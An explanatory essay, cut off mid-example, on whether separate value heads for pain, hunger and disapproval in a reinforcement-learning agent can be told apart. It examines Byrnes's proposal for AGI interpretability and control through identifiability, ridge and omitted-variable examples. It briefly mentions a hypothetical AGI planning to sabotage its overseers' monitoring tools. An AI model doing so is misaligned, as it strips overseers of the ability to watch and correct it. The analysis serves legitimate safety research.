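# Can separate value heads be told apart when pain, hunger and social disapproval occur together?

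## What separate value heads are and what their names are meant to tell an observer

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical signal called the reward. The agent acts, receives a reward or a penalty, and shifts towards actions that have brought it more reward. Psychologists studied the same process in animals long before computer scientists programmed it, and the two fields still share much of their theory. Food, pain and the approval of others affect an animal's learning roughly as points affect a program learning a game.

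Reward only marks what is good or bad right now. To choose between actions, an agent also needs a value function to estimate future reward. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards, with later reward counting for less. Reaching for a hot pan has a bad value before any bad reward arrives, because it usually leads to a burnt hand. Thoughts and plans have values too, so someone who merely considers grabbing the pan finds the idea unattractive.

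Most designs learn one value function from one reward. An agent with innate signals for pain, hunger and social disapproval could instead have three, each predicting one signal. These are called value heads because they are usually separate outputs on top of a neural network's shared layers. Each head is named after its signal so that an observer can use the heads to see why the agent favours one plan over another. It is less clear whether the names are reliable when the signals tend to occur together, because an agent that seldom hurts itself without also missing a meal and being scolded has had little chance to learn which event goes with which signal.

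### How a head learns

The usual way to learn values is temporal-difference (TD) learning. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, gave the first formal results on it and illustrated it with a weather forecaster who puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. On Tuesday, a TD learner raises its prediction for days like Monday because the newer forecast is higher. A conventional learner would wait until Saturday and then correct all the week's forecasts against the actual weather.

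Correcting one guess by another can work better than correcting it by the real outcome. In Sutton's example, a certain board position has, in long experience, led to a loss nine times in ten. A player reaches it from a position it has never seen before, and then happens to win. The conventional learner credits the new position with a win, while the TD learner reaches the sounder conclusion that the new position is bad, because it led straight to a bad one. The drawback is that an earlier state takes on the next state's forecast, including any mistakes in it.

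Sutton presented TD learning as a way to predict arbitrary events and not only rewards, so a designer can run it several times over, once for each innate signal. Write r_i for the amount of signal i that the agent receives at a given step, counted as a positive quantity even when the signal is unpleasant. Write V_i for the output of the corresponding head, its estimate of the discounted future amount of that signal. After each step the head computes

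error_i = r_i + γ V_i(next state) − V_i(state)

and moves V_i(state) part of the way in the direction of the error. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a signal counts if it comes one step later.

Suppose an agent climbs a shaky ladder, falls and injures itself, and one step later feels pain of size 1. Take γ = 0.9, let the pain head correct half of each error, and start all forecasts at zero. The first fall changes only the forecast for the injury, which rises to 0.5. On the second fall, the step from ladder to injury still brings no pain, but the injury now has a forecast of 0.5, so the error at the ladder is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the ladder's forecast rises to 0.225. With enough falls, the injury's forecast settles at 1 and the ladder's at 0.9. The pain head thus learns to forecast pain from earlier events that do not hurt, while the hunger head stays at zero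 because there is no hunger to predict. The robotics paper *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) trains a critic (the part of an agent that estimates value) using the same error formula for each head, plus a switch that drops the future term when an episode ends.

To choose between plans the agent needs one number, and it gets it by weighting and adding:

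V = sum of m_i V_i

The drive weight m_i sets how much signal i matters and in which direction, so it is negative for pain, hunger and disapproval. *Reward Bases*, a model of learning in animals, uses the same kind of weight.

This sum is exact in two ways. First, the agent ranks plans by V, and V is the sum of the weighted heads, whatever the heads have learned. Second, the true values add up in the same way, provided that the reward is itself a weighted sum of the signals and that every head uses the same discount and predicts the consequences of the same behaviour. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) explains that a linear combination can be taken before or after averaging and summing over time, so adding the components and then predicting gives the same result as predicting each one and then adding. *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (2026) uses this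 identity to split a value into one term for each intermediate goal. Any doubt about value heads therefore has to concern what each term means rather than whether the terms add up.

### Byrnes's proposal

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposed this arrangement in 2021 as a way to keep control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with the full range of human intellectual abilities. He began *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* with two complaints about ordinary value functions. One is that they reveal almost nothing. A system thinking about its own thought processes may be planning to sabotage its overseers' monitoring tools or looking for a harmless way to reason better, and the value function outputs a high number in both cases.

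Byrnes's other complaint is that learned values lag behind a change in the reward. He imagines an alien who deletes from someone's brain the desire for admiration by people they look up to. The person goes on telling jokes, watches friends laugh, feels nothing, and after a while stops. Much later they give up watching football, having never noticed that they only became a fan to fit in. Each habit the old reward supported has to fade at its own pace. Byrnes did not want to wait that long for a powerful machine's values to change after its designers found a mistake in its reward.

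Byrnes's remedy is to feed the reward components into the system separately, have it predict each one by TD learning, and add up the predictions only when it compares plans. The policy, which generates thoughts and actions to consider, still learns from the total error. He expected the system to behave the same, and guessed that using twenty value outputs instead of one would increase computation by a few per cent. He labelled the post brainstorming and had run no experiment. He knew of no earlier work that matched the idea, but commenters soon pointed him to some. By August 2021 he had come to think that the human brain does roughly the same thing.

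He makes two claims for the design. The first, about interpretability, is that when a thought has a high value, an observer can see which reward component that value ultimately came from, however indirect the path from the thought to the reward. For example, a thinking habit might be attractive because it helps with brainstorming, which helps with proving theorems, which helps with fixing code, and so on down to some innate drive. In the simpler ladder example, the forecast stays in its own value head as it passes back from state to state, so the observer does not need to understand the thought to identify the source of its value.

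The second claim is that designers who regret including a component can set its weight to zero, and the system will immediately start comparing plans as if the component had never existed. Byrnes concedes that the policy would take longer to change. The old ideas would still come to mind, and the agent might sometimes act on one from habit, but it would find the idea unappealing as soon as it considered it. One commenter objected that this delay applies only to "model-free" learners, which store values without a model of the world. On this view, a "model-based" agent can look ahead, see that approval no longer counts, and change course immediately. Byrnes replied that both terms cover too many different designs to support a clear distinction.

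*Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series first published in 2022, made the proposal part of a theory of the brain. In this theory, a "Steering Subsystem", which Byrnes places mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains hardwired circuits for innate drives, such as avoiding pain and eating when hungry. "Thought Assessors" learn from experience to predict the Steering Subsystem's signals from whatever the brain is currently thinking. Each assessor predicts one signal, such as a sweet taste or the need to cry. Byrnes recommends that a brain-like AGI also have an assessor for each drive's contribution to the overall value of a thought, and these are value heads in the sense used here. His announcement of the finished series, *intro to brain like agi safety series just finished*, compares the design to reinforcement learning with a multi-dimensional value function.

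Byrnes calls this "ersatz interpretability", an inferior substitute for real interpretability, because it answers only a short list of questions fixed in advance. He hedges his sample question, which is whether a thought involves eating, or at least something that has gone together with eating before. In *A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!* he also warns against counting on real interpretability, since a brain-like system would have millions of unlabelled concepts and would keep changing them as it ran. Value heads at least come with labels, but Byrnes leaves open whether an observer can rely on them in a very powerful system. He treats that as essentially the problem of "inner alignment", that is, whether the learned value of a plan agrees with the reward the plan would really bring, and he describes it as unsolved in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical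 alignment problem*, last revised in January 2026.

### An agent with three cues

For example, an agent might notice three cues (an injury, a scolding and a missed meal) and have three innate signals (pain, disapproval and hunger). In its world, injuries produce only pain, scoldings only disapproval and missed meals only hunger. But the three cues tend to occur on the same day. The agent might fall on the way home, arrive late, find the food gone and be scolded.

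Suppose that the three cues have always occurred together so far, and that pain of size 6 has followed each time. The pain head adds up a weight for each cue that is present. It could put a weight of 6 on the injury and nothing on the rest, 6 on the missed meal and nothing on the rest, or 2 on each of the three. All three weightings fit the agent's experience equally well, and more days of the same kind would not help to choose between them. Their predictions differ only when the agent considers something new, such as skipping lunch to finish a job, for which they predict pain of 0, 6 and 2 respectively.

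In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the data determines it uniquely. If two different values would produce the same distribution, the quantity is not identifiable, and even unlimited data of the same kind could not settle which value is right. In the example, the pain head's forecast for a day with injury, hunger and scolding is identifiable, but the weight it puts on each cue is not. Identifiability also depends on the kind of data. Observing one injury on a day with a full stomach and no scolding would rule out some of the candidate weights.

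In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes describes the same problem for the value function as a whole. Many value functions agree with the entire history of rewards but extend differently to thoughts the agent has never had. His example is a penalty for lying versus a penalty for getting caught lying. Splitting the reward into named parts narrows the problem, because the pain head never receives a hunger signal, but doesn't remove it, because every head still takes all the cues as input.

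### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Suppose the agent must now choose between a short way home over a high wall and a long way that would make it late for dinner. We assume for now that the heads' forecasts are correct.

| Head | Drive weight | Forecast, short way | Forecast, long way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| Disapproval | −2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Hunger | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total value V | | −4 | −7 |

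When the agent climbs the wall, an observer might ask how much of its signal each head predicts and whether that prediction is accurate. Anyone who records the signals can check this. If the agent takes the long way often enough and disapproval averages the predicted 2.5, the disapproval head is accurate for that route.

Which drive moves the agent depends on the weights as well as the forecasts, and on the difference between the two plans more than on the size of any one number. Disapproval favours the short way by 4 points and hunger by 2, while pain counts against it by 3. With the disapproval weight at zero, the totals would be −3 for the short way and −2 for walking round, so the agent would walk round. Fear of disapproval therefore decides the agent's choice, and both of Byrnes's claims hold in this case. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for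 Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built a measure of this kind of influence for engineers who want to know what drives an artificial agent's decisions. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) also treats the separate numbers as an explanation of an agent's choice. Such explanations don't cover habits, at least in Byrnes's design, because the policy learns from the summed error and keeps no record of which drive shaped it.

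Neither question is about which cue a forecast relies on. Suppose that lateness has always meant both a missed meal and a scolding, and that the disapproval head bases its forecast entirely on the missed meal. Tonight the rest of the household is away, so nobody will scold the agent. The head still outputs 2.5 for the long way, and the agent still climbs the wall. An observer who concludes that "it is avoiding disapproval" has correctly named the term that decided the choice, but no disapproval is coming, and the agent rejects the long way because of the missed meal.

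The example also weakens the control claim. A designer who wants the agent to stop minding missed meals would naturally set the hunger weight to zero. The totals become −4 and −5, and the agent still goes over the wall, because part of its aversion to missed meals is in the other head.

A disapproval head that responds to a missed meal may be working as intended. A value head's job is to predict its signal from whatever cues work, and in this agent's past a missed meal was an excellent predictor of disapproval. The name "disapproval" accurately describes the signal the head learned from, but an observer can be misled by reading it as a description of what the head responds to.

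Someone who has only a total can't recover its components, because countless combinations of pain, disapproval and hunger would produce the −7 for the long way. Byrnes's design avoids this problem by feeding each signal to its own head from the start. The problem remains for anyone who has only a single reward to train on, or only the agent's choices to go by.

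## Theory: what the data settle when every signal is recorded separately

Byrnes's design gives each head its own signal, but the head still has to learn which cues go with that signal. The mathematics is exact for linear heads, which multiply each cue by a weight and add up the results. Neural networks often have output heads that are linear functions of the last hidden layer, and the mathematics applies to these too, with the numbers in that layer as the cues.

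### The equation each head solves

Write φ for the cue vector, the list of cue values at a given step. If the only cues are injury and scolding, an injury without a scolding is φ = (1, 0). Head i has a weight for each cue, w_i is the list of those weights, and the forecast V_i is w_i·φ, the sum of each cue times its weight. After each step, linear TD learning changes the weights by

α (r_i + γ w_i·φ′ − w_i·φ) φ

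where φ′ is the cue vector one step later and α is a small step size. The bracket is the usual TD error. Multiplying it by φ means that an absent cue keeps its old weight.

Learning settles when these changes average out to zero. Writing E for the average over the agent's experience, and moving the terms that contain w_i to one side, gives

A w_i = b_i, where A = E[φ(φ − γφ′)ᵀ] and b_i = E[φ r_i]

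A is a square table with one row and one column per cue. With γ = 0 it records how often the cues occur together, and with a larger γ it also records which cues follow which. The list b_i records how much of signal i arrives with each cue. If A has an inverse, there is exactly one solution.

We can check this on the earlier ladder example, with "on the ladder" and "injured" as the cues and every climb ending in a fall. Up to a common factor, the rows of A are (1, −0.9) and (0, 1), and the pain head's b is (0, 1). The second row gives "injured" a weight of 1, and the first row then gives "on the ladder" a weight of 0.9, as before. The hunger head has the same A, but its b is (0, 0), so both its weights are zero.

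The signal r_i enters the equation only through b_i. A depends on the cues and on how the agent behaves, and it is the same for every head. The pain head's estimate therefore can't include the hunger signal, however often the agent is hungry and in pain at the same time. This holds only if the heads have separate parameters. The loss in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* is a sum of squared errors, one for each reward component, and with separate parameters each term changes only its own head. If the heads share a trunk, the terms can push the same parameters in different directions, which MacGlashan and colleagues had to correct for.

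A pain head can still credit pain to the wrong cue. Suppose over 100 days the agent has both an injury and a scolding on 45 days, only an injury on 5, only a scolding on 5, and neither on 45. Injuries cause pain of size 1 and scoldings cause none. Here γ = 0, so each head predicts only the current signal, and any weight on the wrong cue is a misattribution. With a larger γ, an injury could rightly carry weight in the disapproval head because a scolding tends to come later.

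The pain head's b is (0.5, 0.45) and A has rows (0.5, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.5), so the only weights that solve the equation are 1 for injury and 0 for scolding. A learner that only counted coincidences would attribute pain to both, because scolding occurs with pain almost as regularly as injury does. Given exact averages, the ten days on which only one of the cues occurred are enough to determine the weights.

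### Signals that rise and fall together

In this example pain and disapproval have a correlation of 0.8, which does no harm. The signals could also be correlated for another reason. On hot days, for example, injuries may hurt a little more and people may scold a little more harshly, regardless of the cues. The heads' errors then tend to be large on the same days. An unusually harsh scolding therefore suggests that the day's pain was also unusually high and shouldn't be attributed entirely to the injury, so training the heads separately might seem wasteful.

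Econometricians call this situation "seemingly unrelated regressions", meaning a set of equations linked only through their errors. Fitting the equations together by generalised least squares accounts for the correlation between the errors and is usually more precise than fitting each equation alone. But Qian and Bednarek (2015), in *Partial efficient estimation of SUR models*, credit Zellner's 1962 paper with the result that the joint and separate fits give numerically identical answers if every equation has the same explanatory variables. Value heads that all receive the same cues meet this condition.

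Pollock, in *Seemingly Unrelated Regressions*, gives a proof of a few lines. Let X be a table with a row for each day and a column for each cue, let Y hold the recorded signals, one column per signal, and let Σ hold the variances and correlations of the errors. The joint estimate multiplies the signals by

(Σ⁻¹ ⊗ XᵀX)⁻¹ (Σ⁻¹ ⊗ Xᵀ)

where ⊗ means that each entry of the first table multiplies a full copy of the second. Inverting the first bracket turns its Σ⁻¹ into Σ, which cancels the Σ⁻¹ in the second. What remains is (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY, and each column of that is an ordinary regression of one signal on the cues. The intuition is that the disapproval head's leftover errors, once it has fitted its own data, are uncorrelated with every cue. They contain nothing that could move the pain head's weights on those same cues.

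Qian and Bednarek also ran simulations with three equations and error correlations of up to 0.9. In one set, all three equations shared an explanatory variable and the third had an extra one. For the first two equations, the separate and joint fits had the same mean squared error to four decimal places. For the extra variable in the third, the separate fit's error was 6.6 times the joint fit's at a correlation of 0.9 with 100 observations. Joint fitting therefore helps when the equations have different explanatory variables. *Systems of Regression Equations*, an econometrics textbook chapter, also notes that the two methods stop being equivalent once an analyst restricts any of the weights. A designer who gave the hunger head only food-related cues would be restricting its weights on all other cues to zero. Separate training would still be right on average, but it would no longer be the most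 precise method.

Zellner's result covers only γ = 0, because with a larger γ a head partly learns from its own later forecast and the fit is no longer an ordinary regression. But the equation A w_i = b_i excludes other heads' signals for any γ below 1.

### Cues that never come apart

Without the ten informative days, the agent has an injury and a scolding together on half its days and neither on the rest. Every entry of A is then 0.5, so A has no inverse. For the pain head, both rows of the equation reduce to the same condition, that the two weights add up to 1. Weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (7, −6) all satisfy it.

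Most theoretical work excludes this case by assumption. *Finite Sample Analysis of Linear Temporal Difference Learning with Arbitrary Features* (Xie, Chandra and colleagues, 2025) compares ten earlier analyses of linear TD, nine of which require that no cue be a weighted sum of the others. The exception is *Almost Sure Convergence of Linear Temporal Difference Learning with Arbitrary Features* (Wang and Zhang, 2024). Wang and Zhang consider the requirement unrealistic for two reasons, both of which apply to a brain-like agent. An agent that receives its observations one at a time cannot check the requirement in advance, and usually nobody can guarantee it when a neural network produces the cues.

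Wang and Zhang prove that the equation always has at least one solution and that all its solutions give the same forecasts on the states the agent experiences. (With infinitely many states there may be exceptions, but the agent has zero probability of meeting them.) The main step is short. Suppose two solutions differ by a list of weights u, so that A u = 0, and write v for the forecast u·φ that u would make on its own. Then

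0 = uᵀA u = E[v²] − γ E[v v′] ≥ (1 − γ) E[v²]

The inequality holds because, once the agent's experience has settled into a steady pattern, v and v′ have the same average square, and their average product can't exceed it. Since γ is below 1, E[v²] must be zero. The difference between the two solutions therefore contributes nothing on any state the agent visits.

However, u can contribute a great deal to forecasts for other combinations of cues. In the example, u can be (1, −1), which contributes 0 whenever injury and scolding occur together. If the agent considers climbing a wall while everyone is out, the cue vector is (1, 0), and u contributes 1. Adding any multiple of u to the pain head leaves its forecasts for past days unchanged, so we can choose a multiple that makes its forecast for this plan as high or as low as we like.

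So an observer could check a head with underspecified weights against the recorded signal indefinitely, find no error, and still not know which cue it relied on. *Loss Dynamics of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* (2023) analyses a learner with more features than states. Its weights are underspecified in the same way, yet its forecasts converge to the true values on every state.

### What the learning rule picks

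A real learner does end up with particular weights. Each update adds a multiple of the current cue vector, so if every day's cue vector is (1, 1) or (0, 0), both weights always change by the same amount. If both weights start at zero and the step size is 0.25, the first painful day has an error of 1 and moves the pain head's weights to (0.25, 0.25). The next has an error of 0.5 and moves them to (0.375, 0.375), and the weights approach (0.5, 0.5).

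Scolding produces disapproval of size 1 on exactly the days when injury produces pain of size 1, so the disapproval head has the same b, updates and final weights as the pain head. The two heads therefore respond to every possible thought in the same way, even though each learned only from its own signal.

The heads agree partly because the signals have the same average size. If the injury caused pain of 6 and the scolding caused disapproval of 2, the weights would be (3, 3) and (1, 1). An observer could then tell the heads apart on an ordinary bad day and would read the correct amounts, but both heads would still split their forecasts equally between the two cues.

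The equal split comes from the algorithm. *Direction Matters* (2020) explains that in regression, gradient descent never moves in a direction orthogonal to the data, so it reaches the perfect fit closest to its starting point. If the weights start at zero, that fit is the "minimum norm" solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. *Deep learning* (2021), a statistical survey, calls this implicit regularisation because the preference comes from the algorithm rather than from the objective. TD learning with a larger γ behaves the same way in this respect, because its updates are also multiples of experienced cue vectors.

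The final weights depend on the initial ones. If the pain head's weights start at (0.6, 0), the difference between them stays at 0.6, and they finish at (0.8, 0.2). Wang and Zhang show that the averaged version of linear TD always converges to a point that depends on the initial weights. They leave open whether the weights of the noisy algorithm always settle at a single point or only approach the set of solutions. In the two-cue case they do settle, because the difference is constant and the sum converges to 1. *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* (2021) finds that whether a linear network with a hidden layer reaches the minimum-norm solution also depends on its initialisation.

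The result also depends on how the cues are coded. Suppose the agent's senses register an injury as 2 and a scolding as 1. The minimum-norm weights are then 0.4 and 0.2. Multiplying each cue by its weight gives a forecast of 0.8 for an injury alone and 0.2 for a scolding alone. Both heads learn these weights, so the "disapproval" head responds four times as strongly to an injury as to the scolding that causes disapproval, only because the injury cue is larger.

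Suppose an agent with the equal coding considers the wall while everyone is out. The true forecasts for an injury alone are pain 1 and disapproval 0, but the heads output 0.5 for each. With drive weights of −1 for both signals, the total is still −1, which is correct. The agent therefore avoids the wall exactly as much as it should, and nobody could tell from its behaviour that the breakdown is wrong. An observer who relied on the heads would wrongly attribute half the aversion to fear of disapproval.

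With a drive weight of −3 for disapproval, the mistake does change the total, which is −2 when it should be −1. If a designer notices that the agent is too cautious and switches off the disapproval weight, the total becomes −0.5. The agent is now too careless about injuries, although the designer never changed the pain weight, because part of the aversion to injury was in the disapproval head, as with the missed meals earlier.

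### Cues that nearly coincide

In most cases, the cues sometimes occur separately, A has an inverse, and unlimited data would identify every weight. With limited data, a learner's estimates of the weights can still be far off.

Suppose that both cues vary from day to day, and measure each from its own average in units of its own standard deviation. Let ρ be the correlation between them. The textbook chapter's formula for the uncertainty of the weights, applied to two such cues and n days, gives each weight a variance of

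σ² / [n(1 − ρ²)]

where σ² is the variance in the signal that the cues don't explain, such as the difference between one injury and another in how much it hurts. Compared with uncorrelated cues, the variance is 5.3 times as large at ρ = 0.9 and 50 times as large at ρ = 0.99. With σ = 1 and 100 days, the typical error in a weight is 0.10 for uncorrelated cues, 0.23 at 0.9 and 0.71 at 0.99. So at 0.99 a pain head could easily give scolding, whose true weight is 0, something like 0.7. It would then tend to give the injury about 0.7 too little.

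At ρ = 0.99, the errors in the two weights nearly cancel on ordinary days, when the cues rise and fall together. The sum of the weights is the change in the forecast when both cues rise by one standard deviation. Its typical error is 0.14 for uncorrelated cues and only 0.10 at ρ = 0.99, because a higher correlation gives the head more examples of the cues moving together. Larger errors when the cues differ offset this gain, and over all days the errors in the weights put the forecast off by a typical 0.14 at either correlation. The head's record of accuracy is therefore no worse at ρ = 0.99, although the typical error in each weight is about seven times as large.

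The chapter's formula also implies that if the unexplained variation in pain and disapproval is correlated, as on the hot days, the errors in the two heads' weights are correlated to the same degree. If the pain head's weight on scolding is too high by chance, the disapproval head's weight on scolding is probably too high as well. Zellner's result still holds, so separate training is as good as joint training, and neither head is biased. But two heads that agree about a cue are not two independent pieces of evidence.

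This inflation disappears if σ is zero. If every injury were equally painful and every pain came from an injury, a few days on which one cue occurred without the other would determine the weights exactly, as in the 100-day example. Gradient descent would still take a while to reach them. Starting from zero, it learns the sum of the weights at a rate proportional to 1 + ρ and their difference at a rate proportional to 1 − ρ, so at ρ = 0.9 it learns the sum 19 times as fast.

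After 20 averaged updates with a step size of 0.1, a pain head whose true weights are (1, 0) has weights of about (0.58, 0.40), close to the equal split in the previous example. Their sum is already within 2% of its final value, so on most days the forecasts look as if training were finished. After 200 updates, the weights are (0.93, 0.07). An observer who reads the heads early in an agent's life could therefore see a small prediction error and trust the heads' names when they are least reliable.

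### A penalty on large weights

More data and longer training cure both problems, but they don't cure the next one. Designers often add a penalty to the squared error that grows with the squares of the weights, in order to keep a learner from reacting too strongly to noise. In statistics this is called ridge regression. With γ = 0, a penalty of strength λ changes the head's equation to

(A + λI) w_i = b_i

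where I is the identity matrix, so the penalty simply adds λ to each diagonal entry of A. The inverse now always exists, even for cues that always coincide, and the head has a unique solution. That solution need not be the true one.

Take ρ = 0.9 and λ = 0.1. For the pain head, b is (1, 0.9), since scolding has a correlation of 0.9 with the injury that causes the pain. The two equations are

1.1 × injury weight + 0.9 × scolding weight = 1

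0.9 × injury weight + 1.1 × scolding weight = 0.9

and they give 0.725 for injury and 0.225 for scolding. The disapproval head is the mirror image, with 0.225 on injury and 0.725 on scolding. If the agent considers a plan with more injury and the usual amount of scolding, nearly a quarter of the combined change in the two forecasts appears under "disapproval", where none of it belongs.

The penalty does this because it affects the sum and the difference of the weights very unequally. Both should be 1. The data determine the sum firmly, and the penalty reduces it only to 0.95, while the difference rests on the few occasions when the cues come apart and falls to 0.5. At higher correlations the difference all but disappears:

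| Correlation between the cues | Variance of a weight without a penalty, relative to uncorrelated cues | Pain head's weight on injury, with a penalty of 0.1 | Pain head's weight on scolding, with a penalty of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.909 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 0.725 | 0.225 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 0.522 | 0.431 |
| 1 | no finite value | 0.476 | 0.476 |

In the last row, shrinking the penalty towards zero brings both weights to 0.5, the same solution that gradient descent found when it started from zero. *Deep learning* calls this the "ridgeless" limit of ridge regression.

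The penalised weights are the same after a hundred days or a million, because they come from exact averages, which have no sampling noise. This assumes the designer keeps the penalty fixed relative to the average error per day. If the penalty is instead fixed relative to the total error, its share shrinks as the days add up, and the weights approach (1, 0).

Penalties can still be useful. In a short and noisy record with ρ = 0.99, the unpenalised weight on scolding could be 0.7 or −0.7 by chance, and a steady 0.431 may well predict better. But a designer who chooses the penalty to improve prediction also chooses, probably without intending to, how much of each head's forecast rests on the wrong cue.

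### When a head's weights are identifiable

Separate recording gives each head the right b_i, and separate parameters prevent one head's errors from altering another's weights. The rest depends on the cues. If no cue is a weighted sum of the others over the agent's experience, A has an inverse and every weight is identifiable. In practice the cues also need to come apart often enough for the amount of noise in the signal, and any penalty has to be small compared with the independent variation that remains. (How many such occasions are enough is a matter for the design of tests.)

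An observer often needs only the forecast for a particular plan, which can be identifiable even if the individual weights aren't, provided that the plan's cue vector is a weighted sum of cue vectors the agent has experienced. Any two solutions agree on the experienced vectors, so they also agree on every weighted sum of them. An agent for which injury and scolding always coincide can still have a reliable pain forecast for a plan that involves both at full strength or both at half strength.

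The same rule shows that the agent doesn't need to have met a cue in isolation to identify its weight. Suppose it has had some days with an injury and a scolding, some with a scolding and a missed meal, and some with an injury and a missed meal, but never a day with only one of them. The pain on these days is 1, 0 and 1 respectively. Adding the first kind of day to the third and subtracting the second leaves two injuries and nothing else, with a total pain of 2. An injury alone must therefore bring pain of 1, and the weights on the other two cues must be zero.

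This inference depends on the effects of cues adding up. If being scolded makes an injury hurt more, the linear head will make a confident but wrong forecast for the injury alone. The opposite approach is to assume nothing about how cues combine. The learning rule in *Reward Bases* updates a separate value for each state, and in the paper's demonstration an agent wanders for 1,000 steps around a grid of 36 squares with three kinds of reward. Each square has its own entry, so its value is not affected by another square's cues. But such a table has no information about squares the agent has never visited, and a brain-like agent spends much of its time evaluating new thoughts. It has to generalise to those, and its safest forecasts are for thoughts that recombine familiar cues in ways whose values its experience already determines.

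Even an identifiable weight describes what predicts a signal, which may not be what causes it. For example, an illness the agent can't perceive could cause both the cue and the signal.

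## Theory: common causes and the agent's own behaviour

Suppose an agent has spells of an illness that it can't perceive. It is ill in 20% of periods, and the illness alone causes pain, always of size 1. The illness also makes the agent slow and clumsy, which annoys the people around it, so they scold it in 90% of ill periods and 10% of well ones. A typical 1,000 periods look like this:

| | Ill (pain) | Well (no pain) | Share of periods with pain |
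|---|---|---|---|
| Scolded | 180 | 80 | 0.69 |
| Not scolded | 20 | 720 | 0.03 |

The pain head's input includes the scolding but not the illness. With γ = 0, it learns to forecast pain of 0.69 when someone scolds the agent and 0.03 otherwise. Both forecasts are right, even though scolding causes no pain. If people tossed a coin to decide whether to scold the agent, illness would be equally common with and without a scolding, so pain would accompany 20% of the scoldings and 20% of the periods without one.

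This is a different problem from collinear cues. Apart from a constant for the baseline, the head's only cue is scolding, which varies enough for A w_i = b_i to have a unique solution. That solution gives scolding a weight of 0.67. More data of the same kind would give the same weight, even though scolding has no effect on pain.

### How large the error is

Econometricians call this omitted-variable bias. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, describe it as the difference between a "short" regression, which uses only the observed variables, and a "long" one that also includes the hidden ones. Let S be the cue, U the hidden cause and r the signal, and suppose that the long regression is

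r = a + wS + gU + noise

where the noise is unrelated to S and U. A head that sees only S learns the weight Cov(S, r)/Var(S). Substituting the long regression for r gives

learned weight = w + g × Cov(S, U)/Var(S)

The fraction is the slope from a regression of the hidden cause on the cue. The bias is therefore the hidden cause's effect on the signal multiplied by this slope. *Omitted Variable Bias And How To Deal With It* breaks the bias down the same way. In the example, the covariance of scolding and illness is 0.18 − 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.128, and the variance of scolding is 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.192, so the slope is 0.67. Because w is 0 and g is 1, the weight is also 0.67, and all of it is bias.

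More observations wouldn't reduce the bias, because their number doesn't appear in the formula. A bigger network wouldn't help either, since Chernozhukov and colleagues extend the result to nonlinear predictors. They also show that a hidden cause can affect both the cue and the signal without causing bias. Suppose people scold the agent more when the temperature is far from average in either direction, while pain rises steadily with temperature. If hot and cold days are equally common and equally extreme, their contributions to the bias cancel, and the weight on scolding is unbiased even if the agent can't sense temperature.

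Better senses do help. Suppose the agent can feel a fever, which occurs in 80% of ill periods and never in well ones, whether or not anyone scolds the agent. With a fever, the correct forecast is pain of 1 regardless of scolding. Without a fever, it is 0.31 after a scolding and about 0.01 otherwise. The gap between the forecasts with and without scolding is therefore at most 0.30, down from 0.67, and it would disappear if fever were a perfect sign of illness.

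An observer who doesn't know about the illness can still work out how strong a hidden cause would need to be. In the simplest bound that Chernozhukov and colleagues derive, the bias is at most

√(R² / (1 − R²)) × s

Here R² is the share of the variation in scolding that hidden causes explain, and s is the standard deviation of the pain the head fails to predict, divided by the standard deviation of scolding. (If the head had other cues, R² and the standard deviation of scolding would both refer to the variation in scolding that those cues leave unexplained.) In the example, s is 0.62. Hidden causes that explain 10% of the variation in scolding could add at most 0.21 to the weight. To account for the full weight of 0.67, they would have to explain at least 53%, which is exactly the share that the illness explains. An observer with good reason to rule out hidden causes that strong could conclude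 that scolding does produce some pain. That reason has to come from knowledge of how scoldings arise, because the data can't rule out such causes.

### A correct forecast and a wrong explanation

Whether the label "pain" is corrupt in this case is debatable. The label is sound as a forecast, since the expected pain after a scolding is 0.69 and a head that predicted 0.2 would be less accurate. A scolding can predict pain without causing it, just as a falling barometer can predict a storm without causing it.

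The label may even be right about the agent's motives. If the agent rejects a plan because its pain head forecasts pain, expected pain is the reason, even if the plan would be painless. MacGlashan and colleagues caution that the separate value estimates represent an agent's beliefs and not ground truth. We also explain people's actions by their beliefs, even when those beliefs are false.

The barometer comparison fails because the agent uses its forecasts to choose what to do. Suppose it can prevent a scolding by apologising in advance. According to the pain head's forecasts, the apology would avoid 0.67 of pain, but the agent will be ill just as often and feel just as much pain. The forecast of 0.69 was correct for scoldings that arise in the usual way, but apologising changes how they arise.

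More experience may not correct the mistake. Once the agent always apologises, nobody scolds it, but pain still occurs in 20% of periods. The forecast for a period without scolding therefore rises from 0.03 to 0.2. The weight on scolding stays the same because scolding no longer occurs. The head now forecasts 0.87 for a scolding, so the apology still looks worth 0.67 and the agent keeps apologising.

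A designer who reads the pain head could make the same mistake and ask people to stop scolding the agent, to spare it pain. The agent would be in pain as often as before, because scolding predicts the pain without causing it. So "pain" is a good name for what the head forecasts, and often for what the agent is trying to avoid, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if someone changed a cue such as scolding. The designer could find that out through deliberate trials, but not through passive observation.

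### When the agent's choices link the signals

An agent's own drives can also act as common causes. Most pain depends on behaviour, so a value head can't forecast pain without some assumption about what the agent will do next. Each V_i is therefore tied to a particular policy.

Suppose the agent's neighbour feeds visitors but always asks them to carry logs. Carrying the logs brings pain of 2, and refusing brings disapproval of 3. All drive weights are −1, and for simplicity later signals count in full. The agent carries the logs, because a total of −2 is better than −3. When the agent arrives, its heads therefore forecast pain of 2 and disapproval of 0.

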